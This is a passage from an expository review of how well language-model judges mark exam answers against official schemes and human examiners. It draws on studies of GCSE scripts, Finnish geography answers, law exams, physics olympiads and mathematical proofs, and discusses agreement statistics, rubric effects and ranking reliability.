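The 22 marks also gave less information than their number suggests. One criterion gave half a point for finding the right enthalpy in a table, and GPT-4 awarded it in five of ten markings of the same script. GPT-4's marks for different criteria also correlated with each other much more strongly than the teaching assistants' marks did, which suggests a halo effect like the one in essay scoring.

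Scoring every element separately added nothing in the US law finals that Nagl describes, but detailed criteria still helped GPT-5. Its correlation with the professors' grades across the four exams ranged from .78 to .93 with a condensed rubric and from .66 to .80 with no rubric. The most detailed rubric gave the highest agreement. Four exams are a small basis for a general rule, and Nagl also cites a study in which agreement fell after a model added detail to criteria that people had written.

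### When an official answer is enough

The information a judge needs depends on what it has to decide, which helps reconcile these results. An official answer is usually enough to check a number or a named process, as in most of the Durham questions and several of Lin's. If valid answers can vary, the judge also needs guidance on how much variation to accept. If marks depend on reasoning or on the relative importance of several points, it needs the criteria and their weights. This includes questions with a single correct number, such as AQA's about counting in 60s, if they carry marks for the working.

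These experiments differ in more than the type of question. Lin measured agreement among judges on strong answers by models, while Al Zubaer and colleagues measured agreement with people on student scripts that averaged only 6.4 and 7.4 points out of 18. Criteria may have helped more in law partly because the students had left more out. To separate these explanations, researchers would need examiner-marked, partly correct answers to both kinds of question, and would have to remove the criteria and the official answer in turn.

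Criteria also can't supply a standard that the markers don't share. In the Durham essay experiment, a content guide did not improve the judges' rank-order agreement with human markers, who barely agreed with each other.

GPT-5.1's results are a reason to test the specific judge being used as well. An evaluator who has some answers marked by examiners can run the judge on them with the official answer alone, with the criteria alone and with both, then use the setup that comes closest to the examiners' marks. The test needs to include answers of middling quality, because full and blank answers are easy to mark under almost any scheme.

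## Checks against examiners on students' scripts

Evaluators who have no examiner-marked answers of their own must rely on published tests of judges. Several of the most detailed tests use students' exam scripts, because people already mark these. They measure how well a judge marks the students for whom the scheme was written, so they only partly show how well it would mark a language model's answers.

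### GCSE mock examinations

Fox and colleagues' GCSE set is far larger than the others, with 32,534 answers to 328 questions. Two examiners marked every answer, and each model used the same short prompt for a two-mark calculation as for a 40-mark story. The table shows the best model's average QWK with the two examiners alongside the examiners' QWK with each other.

| Subject | Answers | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other | Difference (95% interval) |
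| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English Language | 899 | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Mathematics | 6,013 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Biology, chemistry and physics | 25,622 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

In every subject, the best model agreed with the examiners at least as closely as they agreed with each other. A model can do this if its marks have less random error than a single examiner's. The science result is the most secure. The model's lead was larger in English than in science, but the English result comes from only eight questions. Fox and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions, which tends to make the intervals too narrow when there are so few. In mathematics, the model agreed with the examiners about as closely as they agreed with each other.

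The table slightly overstates the models' performance, because it shows the best model in each subject, chosen on these same answers, and the highest of several similar scores is usually raised a little by chance. The effect is probably small, because most of the models matched the examiners in mathematics and science, and models of all sizes did so in English. Cost was a poor guide to quality. Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did better in English than the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8.

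All the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, which meant no reasoning for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning might help with long calculations, but Fox and colleagues didn't test this.

On the English essays, the models differed mainly in how harshly they marked. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the examiners' average mark, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest. In a benchmark, a harsh judge would make every tested model look worse against a human pass mark.

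Fox, Samra and Jung work for a company that sells automated marking, so they have an interest in a good result. They have released part of the data, so others can check some of it. The mock papers imitate official ones, but their schemes presumably lack the corrections that a board makes after trying a scheme on real scripts. But Medly's questions are less likely than AQA's to be in a model's training data.

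The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only two examiners. A more consistent pair would have raised the baseline in English and narrowed the model's lead.

### Scanned handwriting and one examiner's habits

About 44% of the mathematics answers included handwriting, but the students wrote on a screen and the software recorded their strokes. Tonmoy and colleagues used harder scripts, which were scanned pages from undergraduates' final examinations. Some pages included tables, equations, program code or diagrams. An expert in outcome-based education helped to develop the rubrics, which did not come from an examining body, and the course examiner gave a mark for each criterion.

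Tonmoy and colleagues trained several open models on 1,483 of the examiner's marks and tested them on 291 others, from 72 answers that the models hadn't seen. Two faculty members regraded those answers using the same rubrics, without seeing the examiner's marks. The three pairs of human markers had QWKs of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. The table compares each marker with the course examiner.

| Marker | QWK | Average error in marks | Same mark |
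| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First faculty member | 0.564 | 0.687 | 33.0% |
| Second faculty member | 0.497 | 0.746 | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | 0.599 | 0.664 | 28.5% |
| InternVL3, untrained | 0.507 | 0.742 | 26.1% |
| Pixtral, untrained | 0.483 | 0.718 | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained | 0.727 | 0.435 | 60.8% |
| InternVL3, trained | 0.707 | 0.448 | 60.1% |
| Pixtral, trained | 0.659 | 0.511 | 55.7% |

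The untrained models are the fairer comparison with the faculty members, because both had only the rubric. The models did about as well as the faculty members, a respectable result for small models reading scanned pages. Training then roughly doubled the share of identical marks. The training and test answers were to the same questions, so the models could learn what this examiner usually gave for a particular definition or diagram. The trained models' agreement with the other two markers would show whether they had also become better at applying the rubric.

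This limits what an evaluator can gain by training a judge on past papers. Tonmoy and colleagues didn't test their models on new questions, and a judge that has learned how an examiner marked last year's questions may have little advantage on new ones.

They also tried putting one or three marked answers in the prompt instead of training the models. QWK fell slightly for all three models, by between 0.01 and 0.05. Marked examples may therefore be a poorer substitute for standardising scripts than hoped. But these were small models, and each example added more page images to the prompt, so larger models might make better use of the examples.

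The overall figures hide large differences between questions. The trained Qwen model's bias over the whole test was only 0.01 marks, but its average error was about 0.12 marks on a fisheries question and 1.62 on an object-oriented programming question, whose answers included code. Nearly every version of every model did worst on the programming question, though 20 criterion marks from one question are too few to show that models are bad at marking code in general.

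### A question from Finland's national examination

Neither of these studies used an official examination, but *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs* (Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra, 2026) did. Its geography question came from Finland's matriculation examination, which students sit at the end of upper secondary school. The 1,016 students who answered it in Finnish in autumn 2023 had to describe three types of rainfall and say something about where each occurs. Their answers averaged 170 words.

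The official guidelines give up to five points for each type: one for naming it, up to three for explaining how it forms and one for a typical location. A teacher marks each script first, and a team of specialist examiners then decides the final grade. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received the guidelines and relevant passages from the textbook. It marked each answer five times, and Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra used its most frequent grade.

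On the scale from 0 to 15, 75% of GPT-4o's grades were within two points of the official grade, including 23% that matched it exactly. 3% were at least five points away. The correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the official grades was 0.87.

These figures are hard to judge because nobody marked the answers a second time, so there is no human baseline. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra consider two points a normal difference between human markers, but they base this on other research. Their data allows two simple comparisons. A marker who gave every student 11 would have been within two points of the official grade 49% of the time. The guidelines list 24 keywords that indicate a correct answer, and the number of different keywords in an answer correlated with the official grade at 0.83, almost as strongly as GPT-4o's grade did.

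So a marker could grade much of this question correctly just by looking for the right terms. GPT-4o's success here is weak evidence that it can grade questions where that wouldn't work.

The errors also followed a pattern, which appears when the published results are grouped by official grade.

| Official grade | Answers | GPT-4o higher | GPT-4o lower | Three or more points apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
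| 0 to 4 | 126 | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| 5 to 7 | 183 | 81% | 4% | 38% |
| 8 to 12 | 483 | 64% | 17% | 25% |
| 13 to 15 | 224 | 14% | 61% | 21% |

GPT-4o gave mediocre answers higher marks than the examiners did, and gave the best answers lower marks. The limits of the scale explain part of this, since no grade can go above 15. But if a judge marked models' answers in the same way, it would understate the difference between a mediocre model and an excellent one.

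Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra also report that translating answers into English raised the share of grades within two points from 75% to 85%. They translated only the 254 answers on which GPT-4o had been at least three points out, and about 100 of these came within two points when GPT-4o marked the English version. The other 762 answers kept their original grades, so none of them could get worse. The 85% is therefore not an estimate of how well GPT-4o would mark the whole set in English.

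Marking the same 254 answers again in Finnish might also have brought a few of them closer, but probably not many, since each grade was already the most frequent of five. The language therefore does seem to have mattered, though measuring its effect properly would require translating every answer. Newer models may also read Finnish better than GPT-4o did.

### Law professors and their own rubrics

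*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), written by six law professors, compares GPT-5's grades with those that professors at leading US law schools had given on their own final examinations before the experiment began. The examinations were in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. On the 205 scripts, the same ones that Nagl describes, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at .78 to .93 when the model was given the professor's rubric, and at .66 to .80 when it was given only a bare prompt.

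The same professor set the questions, wrote the rubric and graded the scripts. Such a rubric gives the judge that professor's priorities, including any peculiarities. Eric Posner, a co-author, concludes in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that the more structured the rubric, the more closely the model will follow a particular professor's approach.

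The correlations with the rubric are well above Klein and Hart's .58 for individual professors, but those professors had no scoring guide and most hadn't written the question they were marking. A fairer comparison would give the rubric to a second professor as well as to GPT-5.

Cope and colleagues' study comes closest to a human baseline with a single question that a professor graded twice. The professor's two sets of grades were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, though Nagl notes that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Another co-author, Daniel Schwarcz, says in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) that it is still unknown whether AI systems grade as reliably as people.

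Posner doubts that there is a correct grade. He thinks most examinations have "a distribution of reasonable grades", so when a professor and a model disagree, the professor may be the one who is wrong. Cope and colleagues suggest using the model to find scripts where its grade differs sharply from the professor's, so that the professor can read them again. This use requires much less trust in the model, because a false alarm leads only to a second reading.

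### What regulators conclude

England's regulator, Ofqual, favours much the same use. In *Using AI in marking* (2026), two of its staff call AI promising for checking human marking and training new markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". They wrote this in January, before Fox and colleagues or Tonmoy and colleagues published their results.

Ofqual's regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, so an AI system can't be the only marker, however closely it agrees with examiners. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains to colleges that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, from NCFE, another awarding body, similarly says that assessors may use AI tools but remain fully accountable for the marks.

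Ofqual's reasoning is more useful to evaluators than its rule. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to make a judge's marks valid. An exam board first has to decide whether the system should predict examiners' marks, reproduce them with all their flaws, complement them or improve on them, because each aim needs different evidence. Tonmoy and colleagues' trained models reproduce one examiner's marks well. If the aim were to improve on that examiner, some of the remaining disagreements might count in the models' favour.

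Williamson also wants evidence that the marks reflect what the examination is meant to assess and that the system treats different groups of candidates alike. This evidence has to come from the qualification's own candidates and types of question. By that standard, a good result on GCSE science is weak evidence of how a system will perform on GCSE English, and the Finnish result covers only one kind of geography question.

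Students in England can challenge their marks, so somebody also has to be able to explain them, which is difficult. Tonmoy and colleagues produced maps showing where on the page their model's attention was highest when it gave a mark. They then covered those parts and had the model mark the answer again. On 30 criteria, this did not change the marks by a statistically significantly larger amount than covering random parts did. Four faculty members reviewed ten of the maps and disagreed about whether they were useful. A judge that quotes the relevant passage for each criterion is easier to check, but as Nagl points out, the quotation doesn't prove that the passage meets the criterion.

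European law also keeps a person in charge of grading. According to Nagl, the EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate students' learning as high-risk, and most of the resulting duties apply from December 2027. German examination law requires examiners to read and evaluate every script themselves. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra similarly propose, based on their results, that models draft grades or check consistency while educators make the decisions.

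Most of these rules don't apply to an evaluator who is testing models, because no student's future depends on a benchmark score. But Williamson's demand for evidence about the particular candidates still applies. A language model is a very different candidate from a 16-year-old, and the examiners in these four studies didn't mark any answers by models.

### From students' answers to models' answers

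Some of the evidence from students' scripts should carry over to models' answers. A judge has to recognise that 2 × 3 × 7 is an acceptable form of 42, or that two phrases describe the same process, whether a student or a model wrote the answer. A judge that can't do this reliably for students is unlikely to do it for models, so students' scripts are a sensible first test. Models' answers are easier to grade in one respect, because they are typed rather than handwritten.

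The levels of agreement are less likely to carry over, because students' answers vary more in quality. Lin's models all averaged at least 79% of full marks, whereas the Finnish grades ran from 0 to 15 with a standard deviation of about 3.9. If r is the correlation on the students' answers and u is the models' standard deviation divided by the students', the expected correlation on the models' answers is

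r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes that the judge's errors stay the same size. If models' answers to the Finnish question were a third as spread out as the students', u would be 1/3 and the correlation would fall from 0.87 to about 0.51. With the same marking errors, the judge would be much worse at telling the models apart, which is usually the purpose of a benchmark.

An evaluator can better estimate a judge's accuracy on strong answers by looking only at the students' best scripts. In the Finnish study, GPT-4o's grade was at least three points too low on 28% of the answers with an official grade of 15. A strong model might well lose marks in the same way. The overall figure of 75% within two points does not show this, because it combines errors in both directions across all grades.

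Students' scripts may not contain the mistakes that models make. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra found that in 1.8% of answers, the human markers gave a lower grade because the student had used keywords incorrectly, which GPT-4o missed. Such answers were rare, probably because students who don't understand rainfall don't know many of the terms either. A language model can easily use all 24 keywords fluently and still get the physics wrong, for example by writing that air cools as it sinks down the far side of a mountain. A judge that relies on vocabulary could mark students' scripts very well but overmark answers like this one.

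Nagl describes a Polish study that suggests the danger is real. An automatic grader had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an examination in public procurement law. It gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three judgments written by models that the examining committee had failed with 8 to 37 points. Three texts are a very small sample, but each mark was at least 48 points too high, whereas only 3% of GPT-4o's grades in the Finnish study were off by a third of the scale or more.

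Models' answers can also be longer than students'. A model with no time limit can write several times the 170 words of a typical Finnish answer, which gives it more chances to include a creditable point but also to contradict itself. The judge therefore needs to apply rules such as AQA's "right + wrong = wrong" more often than it would for students. Asking the tested models to write about as much as students do would make the results from students' scripts more relevant.

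Judges trained on students' marks are probably the riskiest for grading models' answers. In students' work, a long answer with the right terms usually deserves a high mark, so a judge can learn to rely on length and terminology. Williamson also warns that a scoring model trained on human marks can pick up the markers' biases. A judge that works from the prompt alone hasn't learned from those marks, although its general training may have given it similar tendencies.

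## Checks against human graders on answers written by models

The most direct way to test a judge on models' answers is to have people mark the same answers. The Durham markers did this for GPT-3.5's physics answers, but most of those questions carried one or two marks and the markers had no full scheme. Human marks for models' long answers are rarer, especially marks given under an official scheme. Several studies with such human marks compare only totals or averages, which can agree even when the individual marks don't.

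### Errors that cancel in a total

Yu and colleagues made one such comparison for HiPhO, using the theory paper of the 2024 International Physics Olympiad. A human expert marked one set of answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one by Claude Sonnet 4. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the same answers against the official criteria.

| Part of the paper | Gemini: expert | Gemini: judge | Difference | Claude: expert | Claude: judge | Difference |
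| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1, part A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | +0.1 |
| Question 1, part B | 4.4 | 6.0 | +1.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | +0.1 |
| Question 2, part A | 5.2 | 4.7 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| Question 2, part B | 4.3 | 3.8 | −0.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Question 3, part A | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Question 3, part B | 3.8 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
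| Total | 24.8 | 24.6 | −0.2 | 18.7 | 18.3 | −0.4 |

Yu and colleagues describe the differences as under one point, which is true of the totals. On single parts, the judge differed from the expert by as much as 1.6 points. The average gap, ignoring direction, was 0.63 points for Gemini and 0.40 for Claude. Positive and negative gaps almost cancel out in the totals.

That was partly luck. If errors of the same sizes had random signs, the standard deviation of their total would be the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 2.0 points for Gemini and 1.3 for Claude. The total for another set of answers could therefore easily have been off by a point or two.

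GPT-4o's total for the same Gemini answers was 5.9 points below the expert's, about 30 times as far off as Flash's total. But its average error per part was 0.98 points, only about one and a half times Flash's. GPT-4o never gave Gemini more than the expert did on any part, so none of its errors cancelled out.

The totals support the medals that HiPhO awards. The gold threshold on this paper was 20.8 points and the silver threshold 11.1, so the expert and Flash would both give Gemini gold and Claude silver, while GPT-4o would give Gemini silver. But two sets of answers are too few to show that a one-point difference between models is real, and agreement on totals does not show whether the judge applied any particular criterion correctly. With only one expert, the comparison also cannot show how much of the disagreement on each part came from the judge's errors.

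The comparison also tested only the step scores, whereas HiPhO's leaderboard uses the larger of the step score and the answer score. Applying that rule to each part raises Gemini's total from 24.6 to 25.1. HiPhO applies the rule to smaller units than these parts, so the total under its method would be at least 25.1.

### Human markers using an official physics scheme

In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) measured how closely two people agree on models' answers, a measure HiPhO lacks. They didn't test a judge. They collected 600 solutions to six mechanics problems from the German Physics Olympiad. For each problem, o1-preview wrote 20 and GPT-4o wrote 80, using four kinds of prompt. A physics graduate student marked all 600 with the official schemes, and an experienced physics teacher independently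 marked 60 of them.

The average difference between the two markers ranged from 4.5% of the available marks, on a problem about pulling a sled, to 15.2%, on one about a helicopter on Mars. The average across problems, weighted by the marks for each, was about 9.5%. The corresponding figures for HiPhO's judge and expert are 13% for Gemini's answers and 8% for Claude's. The comparison is only rough because the problems and markers were different, but it suggests that Flash's errors on single parts may be no larger than ordinary disagreement between human markers.

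The two German markers then discussed their differences and agreed on how to read the criteria, and the student revised the marks for the other 540 solutions to fit. This probably made the marks more consistent, though Tschisgale and colleagues did not report a second measurement of agreement. An evaluator who compares a judge with human marks from a first reading may therefore treat disagreements as the judge's errors when the human markers would have resolved them by discussion.

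Some of the models' solutions were so alike that one criterion affected all of them. On the helicopter problem, o1-preview scored 9 out of 10 on all 20 attempts. The mark that models most often lost was for relating the rotor's motion to the mass of gas it pushes down each second, which they tended to assume without explanation. A judge that overlooked this gap would probably raise all 20 scores to 10, so 20 such solutions are little more useful for checking a judge than one.

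On another problem, about the Doppler effect, some o1-preview solutions reached the correct result using an approximate formula without deriving it. They got low marks because the scheme gives marks for the derivation. HiPhO's rule of taking the larger of two scores would have given them full marks. When asked where the formula came from, o1-preview supplied a correct derivation, so the low marks were due more to what it had left out of its solutions than to an inability to derive the formula.

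*Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (Mok, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) compares human and automatic marks for the same answers, though the researchers wrote the marking scheme themselves. GPT-4 produced 90 solutions to 30 undergraduate physics problems. Four graduate students and four models marked all the solutions, and the models marked them both with and without the scheme. The models' marks had correlations with the average human mark of 0.58 to 0.75 without the scheme and 0.67 to 0.80 with it.

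Two of these judges had similar correlations with the human marks but gave very different marks. With the scheme, GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.80 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.77. With marks as percentages and x as the human mark, the line of best fit for GPT-4 was 0.92x + 7, so it marked much as the humans did. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the line was 0.45x + 55. On average, a solution that the humans gave 40% would get 73% from Claude, and one they gave 80% would get 91%. Claude's marks would therefore overrate a weak model and shrink the gap between it and a strong one by more than half.

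### Mathematical proofs

Proofs have attracted more of this work, because there is often no final answer to check. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofAutoGrader, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompt contains the problem, a reference solution, guidelines for partial credit and the proof to mark. Luong and colleagues prepared the guidelines for their own benchmark of 60 problems. The guidelines use the seven-mark scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad but are not official olympiad schemes.

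Experts and ProofAutoGrader both marked 840 proofs, one by each of 14 models for each of 60 problems. The experts could give any whole number of marks from 0 to 7, while ProofAutoGrader could give only 7 (correct), 6 (almost correct), 1 (partial progress) or 0 (incorrect). The models' average scores from the experts and from ProofAutoGrader had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

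On individual proofs, the judge most often confused "incorrect" with "partial", which usually makes little difference to the mark. But it also missed serious errors. In one proof, a model showed that A ≥ B and A ≥ C and concluded that B ≥ C, which does not follow. ProofAutoGrader often misses errors of this kind, and Luong and colleagues recommend that people check individual results.

Automatic judges also have difficulty with nearly correct proofs. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports ProofAutoGrader's results on a different set of graded proofs. The judge recognised 91.67% of the correct ones, but it also called 98 of the "almost" proofs correct and 27 of them incorrect. After an AI system rewrote the judge, it made better use of the two middle categories and was about 4 percentage points more accurate overall, but it recognised 6 percentage points fewer of the correct proofs. *RefGrader* (2025)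 likewise found that a judge marking in one pass tended to give too many marks to proofs worth 0 to 4 and was more accurate on those worth at least 5. As with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's physics marks, giving weak proofs too many marks would understate the difference between weak and strong models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse in another of Luong and colleagues' tests, where it had neither the reference solution nor the guidelines. It put 44.3% of 1,000 proofs in the correct category out of four. The best model, o3, got 54.0% right, and guessing would give about 25%. Luong and colleagues offer two reasons for the contrast with ProofAutoGrader's high correlations. The judge had less information, and the test scored each proof separately instead of averaging over 30 problems. Because both changed, the results don't show how much each mattered.

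Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested the effect of the information separately. They used 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with reference solutions and marking schemes from the benchmark project MathArena. People had made the solutions by inserting errors into correct proofs, so they were not ordinary model answers. The errors were designed to lose particular marks, and a judge had to find a flaw in an otherwise convincing argument. Two expert annotators' marks had a QWK of 0.76. They were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point of each other for 85%.

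Without the reference solution and the scheme, no judge had a QWK above 0.53. Supplying both raised the average QWK by 0.06 when each judge marked 16 times and its most common mark was used, but no judge reached 0.70. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the documents because they often failed to follow the reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues always supplied or withheld both documents together, so it is unclear which one helped.

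They also tried their own method, MABGrader. The model first writes an argument for each mark from 0 to 7. It then rates the fairness of one argument at a time, chosen by an algorithm that favours marks whose arguments have been rated highly so far or have rarely been rated. The table compares this method with ordinary marking for four judges, all given the reference solution and marking scheme. Bias is in marks out of 7, and a positive figure means the judge was too generous.

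| Judge | QWK: one marking | QWK: most common of 16 | QWK: MABGrader | Bias: one marking | Bias: most common of 16 | Bias: MABGrader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

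Marking 16 times barely helped the three generous judges, because they were generous nearly every time. MABGrader helped more, perhaps because it makes the model consider the case for a low mark. The results are uncertain because there were only 48 solutions, and the method requires a reference solution. The latest models may also find more of the inserted errors unaided.

Human markers don't always agree about what is wrong with a proof. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several people graded models' answers to 18 research-level questions. They agreed in 93.7% of comparisons on whether the final result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the logic was incorrect. Sometimes a grader rejected a proof because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. A judge's marks on individual criteria could therefore differ from one expert's without being worse.

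### Ranking models and marking answers

ProofAutoGrader's correlations for proofs were 0.93 and 0.96, but when Ospanov and colleagues gave its prompt to the four judges in the table, their QWKs for one marking were between 0.19 and 0.52. Different judges and harder answers probably explain part of the difference, but the correlations also compare the average scores of whole models, and averaging removes a great deal of error.

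Suppose a judge's error on a single proof has a standard deviation of 2 marks out of 7, or 29% of the scale, and the errors are independent. Over 30 problems, the error in a model's average has a standard deviation of 29/√30, or about 5.2 percentage points. On the harder problems, the 14 models' averages from the experts ran from 2.9% to 65.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. The expected correlation between the judge's averages and the experts' is then

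r = 16.5 / √(16.5² + 5.2²) = 0.95

A judge that was routinely off by two marks on a seven-mark scale could match ProofAutoGrader's correlation. ProofAutoGrader's own errors may well be smaller, but we can't tell from the correlation.

The correlation also depends heavily on the best model, a version of Gemini Deep Think that scored 65.7% and that any reasonable judge would rank first. Its score accounts for about 60% of the variance in the 14 averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 were much closer together, scoring between 17.6% and 20.5%. The error in the difference between two models' averages would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so this judge couldn't reliably rank those four. Reducing that standard deviation to 1.5 points, half of a three-point gap, would take more than 700 problems.

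If a judge consistently marks one model's style more generously than another's, the ranking can be wrong however many questions there are, because the bias doesn't average out.

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) shows close agreement on a ranking but much looser agreement on marks. In the study, 23 models answered 74 questions from eight examinations for Brazilian judges, which included writing complete civil and criminal judgments. Four grader models marked the answers out of 10 using the official rubrics. Their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 0 means no agreement on the order and 1 means identical rankings.

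GPT-5.1 gave Gemini 3 Flash an average of 6.08, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7.29. These averages cover 74 questions, so most of the gap is probably due to GPT-5.1 grading more severely. If the pass mark were 6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would each pass three of the top five models, though not the same three. The other two judges would pass all five.

No person marked any of these answers, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the judges does not show that their marks are correct. To check that the judges could recognise excellent work, they had GPT-5.2 write answers using the official rubrics, and these averaged 9.96 out of 10. Like Lin's script of official answers, this was an easy check to pass. LLM judges can also agree with each other more than human examiners do, as *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* found in Thailand.

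### Law answers with human marks

An earlier Brazilian benchmark, OAB-Bench, did include a comparison with official marks. Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, built it from 105 questions from the written part of the national bar examination. The examination board publishes a commented answer and a table of points for each question. For example, in one criminal law question, a candidate gets 0.20 points for naming the principle that punishment can't pass to another person, 0.35 for saying that death ends criminal liability and 0.10 for citing a suitable legal provision.

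The table doesn't cover how examiners treat mixed cases, so the researchers looked for guidance in videos by legal experts, exam tutors and successful candidates, and added what they learned to the judge's prompt. The judge should normally give no points for either the article or the argument if the candidate cites the right article but argues wrongly, but should still give points for a sound argument when the article is wrong. This method takes little effort and recovers some of what examiners learn at standardisation, though it is less reliable than asking an examiner.

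The judge was OpenAI's o1. Nagl reports that its marks were close to the official ones, with an average error per item of between 0.04 and 0.28 points. But the comparison used just three scripts, all by human candidates who had passed, so it didn't test the judge on answers by models or on failing answers, where the judge in the Polish study was badly wrong. The judge then marked answers by four models and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet passing marks in all 21 examinations. That result may be correct, but the comparison with official marks is weak evidence for it.

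*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark drawn from 340 Swiss law examinations, includes human marks for models' answers, but its judges used professors' reference answers without criteria for dividing the marks. Three experts with Swiss law degrees marked the answers. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.70 but a QWK of only 0.49. QWK also falls when markers differ in severity or spread, so the experts must have ranked the answers fairly similarly while using the scale differently.

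The benchmark's creators compared a panel of judge models with the three experts by leaving out each expert in turn. For each answer, they checked whether the panel's mark or the omitted expert's mark was closer to the average of the other two experts' marks. The panel was closer than the first expert on 36 of 50 answers and closer than the second on 34, and it passed the test against all three. But when experts differ in severity, a judge can do well on this test just by marking near the middle of their range. The result supports using the panel in place of one of these experts, but the experts disagreed too much for it to establish that a particular answer got the right mark.

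In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two lawyers marked models' answers to the Greek bar examination for their use of the facts, the articles cited and the legal analysis. The lawyers' agreement was 0.74 on individual marks (Krippendorff's alpha) and 0.85 on which models were better (soft pairwise accuracy). These statistics use different scales, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lawyers agreed more about models than about answers. Nagl reports that the best automatic judge scored 0.86 on soft pairwise accuracy. It seems to compare models about as well as a lawyer does, although it had the advantage of being compared with the lawyers' combined marks.

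Only one of these law benchmarks, *BenGER* (2026), compares a judge with human graders on both human and model answers to the same kind of task. The judge marked German case solutions using a reference solution and ten general criteria, and three reviewers marked each solution without seeing each other's marks. The judge's correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.76 on 30 solutions by people and 0.64 on 15 by language models. Agreement on whether a solution passed, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.60 to 0.40. The judge passed the leave-one-out test on the human solutions but failed it on the models' solutions, where it didn't match any of the five reviewers.

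With so few solutions by models, chance could account for much of this. The judge's average error was also nearly the same in both groups, at 2.69 grade points for people's solutions and 2.87 for models'. If the models' solutions were about 70% as varied in quality as the people's, that alone would lower the correlation from 0.76 to 0.64. Less variation wouldn't explain the failed test, which depends on how close the judge comes to the reviewers' marks. The reviewers may have agreed with each other more closely about the models' solutions, which would make their marks harder to match. Evaluators can check for such a difference by having at least two examiners mark each of a few dozen answers from the tested models.

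## Essays and levels-based schemes

A judge can check whether a biology answer mentions a lack of chloroplasts, in those words or an equivalent, but a scheme that requires an essay to be "perceptive" gives the judge nothing specific to look for. Two markers may agree about everything an essay contains and still disagree about whether it is perceptive or only clear. Essays are therefore difficult for a judge to mark, and the human marks are a poor guide to how well the judge has done.

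### What a level descriptor leaves open

The regulation for marking the Thai bar examination requires both kinds of decision. Its eight tiers depend on whether the candidate's conclusion matches the official answer and on how good the reasoning is. A judge can check the conclusion easily, but *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* points out that the regulation has no wording to separate "somewhat acceptable" reasoning from "acceptable" reasoning. The quality of the reasoning greatly affects the mark, since a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points and a right one with unusable reasoning earns at most 1.

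People also agree less on criteria like these. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), human raters of physics exams had an ICC of 0.93 on whether students recognised the kinematic concepts. The ICC was 0.44 for the choice of principles and 0.41 for the mathematical procedures, which both needed more interpretation. With GPT-4o as an extra rater, the three figures were 0.90, 0.50 and 0.51. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, though their agreement on the last two criteria was low.

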